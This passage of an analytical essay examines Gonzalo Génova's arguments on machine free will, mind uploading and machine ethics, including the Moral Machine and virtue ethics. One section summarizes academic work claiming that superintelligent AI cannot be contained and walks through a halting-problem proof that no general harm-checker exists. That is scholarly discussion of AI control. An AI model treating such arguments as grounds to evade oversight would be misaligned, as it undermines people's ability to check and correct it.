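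Their reply about higher goals raises a similar question about people. Suppose a lawyer retrains as a nurse because she wants to be more useful. If she never chose to care about being useful, she resembles the program that switches goals in obedience to a higher one. If she did choose it, she either had a further reason, which raises the same question, or had none, which makes the choice look arbitrary. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro name two hard problems that they leave unsolved, arbitrariness and how something immaterial could interact with matter. Until someone solves the problem of arbitrariness, it is unclear what a self-determined being would do that a goal-selecting program does not.

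Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar conclusion about existing AI systems from a different argument. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training, data and feedback impose "values" that the systems cannot critically revise. But they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, full autonomy requires, among other things, setting one's own goals, having a reasonable range of options and being able to reflect on one's values.

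New evidence could change the verdict of Formosa and colleagues, because at least some of these abilities could be looked for in a new system. They leave open the possibility that a future system could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. Such evidence could not change Génova's conclusion about computational machines, which follows from the definitions. Calì goes further than Génova in *The capacity of free will* (2023), calling free will a human capacity "irreproducible in AI". Génova allows for free artificial beings but would call them something else.

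### The compatibilist's reply

Compatibilists hold that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. They would accept that the proof is valid but reject its definition of freedom. On a typical compatibilist view, the lawyer is free if she becomes a nurse for reasons she accepts, even if her upbringing explains why she accepts them.

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, applies an idea of this kind to machines. He holds that a being acts autonomously when its behaviour can be explained both by causes and by the being's own reasons. He imagines a household robot that doesn't wash the dishes. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water. If the owner can routinely talk with the robot in this way, Hooker thinks it is reasonable to regard it as an agent, even if the owner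 could predict everything it does from its program. He adds that people who treat it as an agent would then have obligations to it. For example, they should not lie to it merely for convenience or throw it away because they want a newer one.

Génova would presumably answer that the robot's makers gave it the goal of avoiding rust. Hooker's account doesn't require the robot to have chosen that goal, only to have reasons that make sense of what it does. Hooker also concedes that an agent in his sense may not be "responsible" if responsibility means that it could have acted otherwise. His account lacks much of what Génova wants from freedom, and the two are partly talking about different things.

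Génova and Quintanilla Navarro discuss compatibilism briefly. They say they are concerned with freedom in the ordinary sense, the kind that some neuroscientists call an illusion. In experiments by Benjamin Libet and others, the brain activity leading up to a voluntary movement began before the subjects were aware of deciding to move. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro think the arguments of Daniel Dennett, a leading compatibilist, confirm that he too regards freedom as an illusion. Dennett would have disagreed, since he argued that the kinds of free will worth wanting are real.

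In a later paper, *A free mind cannot be digitally transferred* (2022), Génova Fuster, Moreno Pelayo and Parra Corredor discuss Harry Frankfurt, who explained free will through desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire not to want cigarettes. They reply that someone who cannot set these higher desires is not free by the paper's definition. That is true, but compatibilists reject that definition.

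In *Semiótica, computación, mecanicismo y libertad*, Génova (2022) argues separately against mechanism, the view that physical laws completely explain thought. If one person believes that 2 + 2 = 4 and another that 2 + 2 = 3, and each belief is just the product of a personal history, Génova asks what makes one of them right. A working calculator and a broken one obey the same laws of physics, so physics alone can't distinguish correct answers from mistakes. He concludes that reasoning requires freedom and that nobody can rationally defend mechanism. C. S. Lewis and Alvin Plantinga had made related arguments. Génova also addresses the question in the essay's subtitle, whether this supports the existence of God, and answers that it only removes an obstacle to belief.

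The calculators show that describing how a device works is different from saying whether its answer is correct, but not that a determined process cannot be reliable, since the working calculator is both determined and right. A compatibilist could say that a person is also both determined and right when checking a sum causes her to notice a mistake and correct it. Génova mentions Dennett's view in this essay and calls it very unsatisfactory, but doesn't discuss it.

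### The objection to the Turing Test

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro object to using this test as a model of human intelligence, and their objection applies to both the imitator and the interrogator.

The imitator's designers have to specify what it should imitate. They can program typical human behaviour, somewhat erratic and somewhat purposeful, but a free person has no fixed goal for them to copy. Even a robot that refuses its owner's orders is doing what its programmers designed it to do. The tester's problem is that a free person can decide to fail the test by pretending to be a machine. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro also cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin for the result that no algorithm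 can always tell whether a sequence of numbers is random. They infer that no algorithm can distinguish behaviour with a purpose from behaviour without one.

This inference is doubtful, because randomness and lack of purpose are different things. A dripping tap can be regular without an aim, and a well-encrypted message looks random although somebody wrote it for a reason. The more general point is sounder. We could not tell from messages alone whether a being was following goals it had chosen or goals from its programmer, because two such beings could send exactly the same messages.

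However, this also weakens the claim that free behaviour is "not computable". A program could reproduce any finite conversation if someone stored the right replies in advance. On Génova's view, a computer must therefore lack the ability to originate its own goals, since it could produce any particular piece of behaviour. He and Quintanilla Navarro accept that their objection fails if human beings are not free, and that the test can still guide AI research.

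### Why a free mind could not be copied as bits

In 2022, Génova and two colleagues from his requirements work, Moreno and Parra, applied the proof to mind uploading, the idea of measuring the state of a brain and transferring it to a computer. They mention two technical obstacles. Nobody knows which features of the brain one would have to measure, or how precisely. Turning continuous measurements into digital ones also loses information through rounding. People don't notice this loss in recorded music because their hearing is limited, but a brain might not tolerate it.

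Their main argument is meant to hold even if engineers overcame these obstacles:

1. A digital copy of a mind would be a finite sequence of bits, that is, of ones and zeros.
2. Modern computers store programs and data in the same form, so one can interpret any sequence of bits as a program.
3. A machine that executes a program is not free, according to the 2018 proof.
4. Therefore no finite sequence of bits can completely represent a free mind.

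They compare the bits to a musical score, which is both a description of a piece and a set of instructions for playing it. They say that their argument rules out sending a free mind digitally from one living brain to another. It leaves open digitally copying a mind that isn't free, or transferring a mind between brains by non-digital means.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, which show at most that a computer running the bits would not be free. To conclude that the bits cannot describe a free mind, one must also assume that a complete description of such a mind would itself be free when a computer executes it. But descriptions often lack the properties of what they describe. A file could record the position and speed of every drop in a rainstorm without being wet, even if a computer executed it as a program.

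The gap is clearest when both the original and the copy are living brains. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium's entire genome from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell, which then grew and divided. They used the file to build the genome, but the bacterium was not a computer executing the file. If people could ever record a brain's state in enough detail and rebuild it in living tissue, the new brain would not be executing a file either, so the 2018 proof, which concerns computational machines, would not apply to it. The rebuilding might still fail because a finite record leaves out something essential, but the main argument was supposed to work without relying on the limits of measurement and rounding.

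Génova's essay on semiotics supports this criticism. He argues that the link between bits and what they represent is partly conventional. Engineers could swap the meanings of 0 and 1, just as a shopper can use a plus sign for either "bought" or "still to buy". By the same reasoning, a sequence that serves as a program under one convention can serve as a description under another, and being runnable doesn't make it only a program.

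## Work with Valentín Moreno and María del Rosario González on machine ethics

Génova joined the academic debate on machine ethics through a workshop of computer scientists at the PRIMA conference on multi-agent systems in October 2017. The participants published their initial conclusions the following February in *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni et al., 2018), which asks whether people can and should build machines that reason about ethics. Neither Moreno nor González is among the paper's nineteen authors.

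In his one-paragraph contribution to the paper, Génova pointed out that designers have been "teaching" ethics to machines for decades, because a machine that chooses between courses of action always relies on somebody's idea of which is better. With machine learning, the machine can extract that idea from examples people have labelled, so nobody has to write it down. Génova objected that both methods treat ethics as a code of conduct and leave out how a machine could recognize a being worthy of respect. In the same paper, Maite Lopez-Sanchez proposed calculating which norms best promote a society's shared values. In much of his later work on the subject, Génova argues that such calculations leave out the most important part of ethics.

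Génova, Moreno and González first made this case together in "A Lesson from AI: Ethics Is Not an Imitation Game", written in 2020. One of its examples compares staying at home during the pandemic with stockpiling toilet paper. They argue that one is better than the other because it is more reasonable, not because more people do it. They accept that a self-driving car might usefully copy local drivers, since a car programmed for Stockholm would be a disaster in Rome, but they refuse to call this ethics.

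The article also conflicts with Moreno and Génova's 2020 requirements research, in which they recommended learned rules partly because engineers can read them. Here they say that a decision tree large enough to cover most cases is no longer simple and becomes just another formula.

Génova and his co-authors want algorithms to reflect ethical values, but deny that the values themselves can be calculated. Wright (2022), in *A Lesson From AI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was more dismissive and found the phrase "programmed ethics" almost an oxymoron.

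### Asimov's laws and three difficulties

Génova, Moreno and González (2023) develop the argument at greater length in *Machine Ethics*. They begin with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two. Génova and colleagues call the laws naïve, but think any ethical code for machines would run into the same three difficulties.

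One problem is recognizing who deserves protection. A self-driving car has to tell whether a shape at the roadside is a person or an animal. If its makers also want it to respect intelligent machines or extraterrestrials, they can't rely on DNA or any other biological sign, so they would need what the paper calls an "ethical dignity test". People would also try to fool the test. Armies already use decoys, and a humanoid robot could pretend to be a child.

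However, a robot doesn't need a perfect test if its makers can choose which mistakes it makes. A car that brakes for a scarecrow usually loses only a few seconds. Erring on the side of caution works badly for weapons, because an enemy can exploit it, but that may be a reason not to give robots weapons. It also doesn't settle whether a pig deserves respect, which people have to decide with or without robots.

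Another difficulty is predicting consequences. If only immediate effects counted, a robot could still kill by arranging for its victim to die a week later. Any longer time limit would be equally arbitrary, and the future depends partly on what the robot itself does. Génova and colleagues add that, mathematically, no program can determine in every case whether another program will harm people.

The proof is short. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an early version of the article that Génova cites, start from Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program *T* and input *I*, whether *T* eventually stops. Now consider this program:

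    HaltHarm(T, I):
        run T on I
        then harm humans

Running *T* in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* stops. A perfect harm-checker would therefore also reveal whether *T* stops, which is impossible.

This rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but people can still prove things about particular ones. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which says powerful AI is impossible to contain, notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". Formal verification uses proofs to show that a program behaves as intended. Alfonseca and colleagues think it cannot help with a superintelligent machine, because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and such a machine would take the whole state of the world as its input.

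Turing's theorem is less restrictive than this suggests. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system kernel written in the ordinary programming language C, meets its specification. Writing a specification of "harm" that covers everything a robot might do in a kitchen would be much harder. That is a serious problem, but it has little to do with Turing's theorem. Génova and colleagues say only that a robot needs a "reasonably accurate" prediction, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

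They prefer an older approach to ethics that looks first at what a person intends. The first law would then forbid a robot to *intend* harm, which they think requires solving the problems of free will and of what it is to be a subject. But engineers could forbid a robot to make plans whose goal is someone's death, whether or not the robot has a mind. That rule would stop the killer robot without needing a deadline, but a robot would still have to predict consequences to avoid carelessness, such as that of a nurse who means well but doesn't check the dose.

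The remaining difficulty is valuing those consequences. Génova and colleagues imagine a robot that looks after a child and must compare the pleasure of playing with that of eating a sweet, while also considering education and health. To choose, the program has to combine these into one number, typically a weighted average:

value = *w*₁ · pleasure + *w*₂ · education + *w*₃ · health

Some invented scores out of ten show why the weights matter:

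| | Pleasure | Education | Health | Value with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Value with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep playing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Eat a sweet | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5.25 | 7.5 |

The child keeps playing under the first set of weights and gets the sweet under the second. The scores don't determine which set is right. They are also no easier to justify than the weights, and the paper asks whether anyone could measure dignity with electrodes.

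Parents face the same choice, though. A father who allows sweets at birthday parties but not before dinner is weighing pleasure against health, even if he never thinks of a number. Another good father might choose differently. The choice is no less arbitrary without numbers, and writing them down at least lets other people see them and object.

A program could also exclude some actions altogether, such as leaving the child alone by a swimming pool, and weigh only the remaining ones, instead of putting everything into one sum. This resembles the "moderate deontologism" that Génova and González defended in 2007.

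### Learning by objective and by imitation

If nobody knows the right weights, a machine might learn them. Génova and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this.

In learning by objective, people can tell whether the machine has succeeded. A program that learns a game, for example, depends on a definition of winning. In tic-tac-toe, it can explore every possible game, mark each one as a win, loss or draw, and work back to the best move in any position. Chess has too many possible games for this, but a program can record which positions have led to wins and revise the record as it plays.

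A machine that learns by imitation needs only examples of what good players do. A chess program could learn from grandmasters' moves without any information about who won. The paper's main example is a program that grades school essays. It can measure features such as spelling, readability and originality, but nobody knows how much each should count. Expert teachers therefore compare essays two at a time, and the program adjusts the weight of each feature until its scores agree with most of their choices.

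Suppose, for illustration, that the program measures only originality and spelling. Essay A scores 8 for originality and 4 for spelling, while essay B scores 5 and 9. If a teacher prefers A, then

8*w*ₒ + 4*w*ₛ > 5*w*ₒ + 9*w*ₛ

which means that originality must count for more than 1.67 times as much as spelling. Now suppose that the teacher prefers essay D, with 6 and 10, to essay C, with 9 and 3. Then originality must count for less than 2.33 times as much. A weight of 2 for originality and 1 for spelling fits both choices. The teacher never had to define literary quality or give a grade.

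Moreno and Génova had done something similar with the aerospace requirements, but those experts judged each text good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The technique works for anything people can compare. The paper's examples include relaxing music and attractive faces, and its next question is what happens when people compare two actions and say which is more ethical.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people to make such comparisons. It showed visitors a self-driving car that was about to kill someone and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. In one scenario the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

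In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 accident scenarios. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were people or pets. Because these factors varied at the same time, the researchers could estimate how much each affected the choice, averaged over the others.

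Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. They also had a weaker preference for sparing executives over homeless people.

Génova and colleagues raise three objections to learning ethics this way. The resulting formula's only justification is that it agrees with the people surveyed, so it gives no reasons for a decision about someone's life. If those people are biased, the formula will be too. And the researchers have to choose whom to ask. If they leave out sadists, they have some idea of right and wrong before the experiment begins.

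The objection about bias is the most convincing, and the experiment's results support it. Hardly anyone would defend a car that preferred to hit homeless people, however many respondents chose that outcome. But Awad and colleagues say policymakers need not follow public opinion. They contrast the preference for the young with a rule proposed by a German ethics commission in 2017, which prohibits distinctions by age. They advise any government adopting such a rule to be ready to explain it, because the public will be angry when a car kills a child.

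The 2018 Moral Machine experiment surveyed opinion and did not train a car, so Génova and colleagues are mistaken to describe the project as simply an application of learning by imitation. Their criticism applies better to a system that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including some of the Moral Machine team, described the same year. That system learned models of individual voters from the website's data and combined their predicted votes to resolve new dilemmas.

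Even then, a machine could learn from human judgements without copying the majority. The essay-grading program learns from expert teachers, not from a vote among pupils. Developers could likewise choose careful judges, ask them for reasons, let them discuss hard cases and discard answers that break an agreed principle. Génova could reply that choosing the judges already requires ethical knowledge, which is his point about sadists. He would be right, so imitation can't be the source of ethics. But a machine could still learn from well-chosen people to behave better than most drivers.

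The paper also cites critics who think engineers should ask how to avoid killing anyone, instead of whom to kill. That is the better aim, but Awad and colleagues point out that cars must distribute risk even when no one has to die. A car that moves away from a cyclist may move closer to an oncoming lorry, so somebody has to decide how much risk each road user should bear.

### Doing the right thing and being good

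Génova and colleagues favour virtue ethics instead of codes and surveys. This tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, is concerned with what makes someone a good person. They think researchers in machine ethics have ignored it because it is hard to turn into rules or calculations. In their account, good people respond to each person as unique and find new ways of doing good. In the paper, they propose "thou shalt not treat a person as *a vector of numbers*" as the first commandment of ethics.

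They connect this with value rationality, reasoning about which ends are worth pursuing. People can use instrumental reason to find the quickest way to finish a task, but not to decide whether the task is worth doing. If instrumental reason is the only kind of rationality, people's ultimate values become matters of taste. Génova and his colleagues think people can reason about those values too, though without converting them into numbers.

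They say much less about how this reasoning works. Two parents who disagree about sweets would learn from the paper to think about the child's good rather than rely on a formula, but they wouldn't learn how to settle their disagreement. In the 2022 article, Génova and his coauthors admit that they have no ready answer to how we know right from wrong.

The commandment also needs qualification. Hospitals allocate donated kidneys using numbers such as waiting time and measures of tissue compatibility. This treats patients partly as lists of figures, but a doctor who ignored the figures and chose the patient she knew best would not obviously respect people more. Using figures does harm when they leave out something important or when staff can't make exceptions.

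Virtue ethics is also closer to imitation than the slogan of the 2022 article suggests. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, and children learn what those are largely by watching others. Génova and his colleagues partly accept this, since they call learning by imitation very human and advise teachers only against relying on it alone.

They conclude that a machine can learn ethics if ethics is only a code of conduct and teaching is only programming or training, but they reject both conditions. They add that robots can perhaps learn to do the right thing, and that this is important, but that wanting to be a good person is something more. Many engineers could agree with this, since an engineer designing a care robot wants it not to drop or deceive patients and can leave open whether it aspires to anything.

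AI companies now use methods that don't fit neatly into either half of the paper's division. Since 2024, for example, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It combines fixed rules with defaults that developers and users can adjust, and leaves many cases to the model's judgement. This approach is closer to the paper's advice to human teachers, that rules may help but ethics has to look beyond them, than to a complete code like Asimov's or a public vote.

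Génova's papers on machine ethics are older than the document, so the comparison is not his. He could answer that OpenAI still decides what the models should aim at, so the models do not set their own ends. He could also repeat the paper's claim that machine learning always produces mechanical behaviour according to a code of rules. But a large neural network contains no list of moral rules that anyone could read. If "rules" means whatever computation the network performs, then everything a computer does follows a code by definition, as in the proof about self-determination. OpenAI and its customers could not learn from this whether a model will behave well in a situation nobody foresaw, but they can get some evidence by testing it.

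### Writing for Spanish readers

Génova has also written about these questions for a wider public in Spain. UC3M's list of his publications includes "Tres leyes para gobernarlos a todos" ("Three laws to rule them all"), from 2021, and a 2022 book chapter on whether machines can learn ethics as humans do. In *La revolución de la IA* (2023), Universidad Complutense de Madrid announced a public talk he would give that November on what makes us human. The summary begins with the widespread belief that progress in AI will almost inevitably lead to free robots.

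Génova's most recent writing on AI in the UC3M list is a chapter in *Inteligencia artificial* (2024), a report by Fundación CYD, a Spanish foundation concerned with universities. In it he repeats much of the 2023 paper for readers without technical training, but says more about what engineers should do. For example, he rejects the idea that a human must always make the final decision. A meat grinder that stops when it detects a worker's hand cannot wait for approval, and speed is one of the main benefits of AI.

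Génova is more worried about responsibility. A system that learns leaves the factory "half designed", because its later behaviour depends on what it learns, and its makers can't foresee all of it. Engineers traditionally require exhaustive tests and hold makers responsible for everything a system does, but Génova thinks that relying only on this approach would mean giving up some of the most promising uses of AI. He also objects, however, to a car whose decisions come from thousands of survey answers, because then neither the manufacturer nor the respondents nor the owner has decided whom it hits. He suggests that putting such a car on the road would be irresponsible.

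In the next paragraph he writes that using imitation to teach cars to drive is not necessarily a mistake, as long as nobody calls it ethical learning. These positions are compatible if he means that a car may copy how people steer and brake but should not settle life-and-death questions by counting votes. He doesn't say exactly where the boundary between the two lies, and even ordinary steering affects who bears the risk.

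Legal liability is one way to deal with the missing decision-maker. In many countries the owner of a dog must pay for injuries it causes, even though the owner never decided that it should bite. A government could make car manufacturers pay on the same basis. This would compensate victims and give manufacturers a reason to test their cars, but still no one would have made the reasoned decision that Génova wants.

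He is certain that the machine itself cannot be responsible, because it is not free, and he thinks making machines more powerful will not change this. He writes that people build machines to be "perfect slaves", whereas they bring free beings into the world by begetting them, not by manufacturing them.

He thinks machines have no rights or personal dignity either, but that it is still generally wrong to beat up a humanoid robot for no good reason, because he believes this harms the attacker, whose aggression may later turn on other people. He compares throwing darts at an ordinary target with throwing them at a picture of one's boss. He makes an exception for engineers testing how much a robot can withstand. The chapter offers no evidence on whether attacking robots makes people more violent, which is a question for psychologists.
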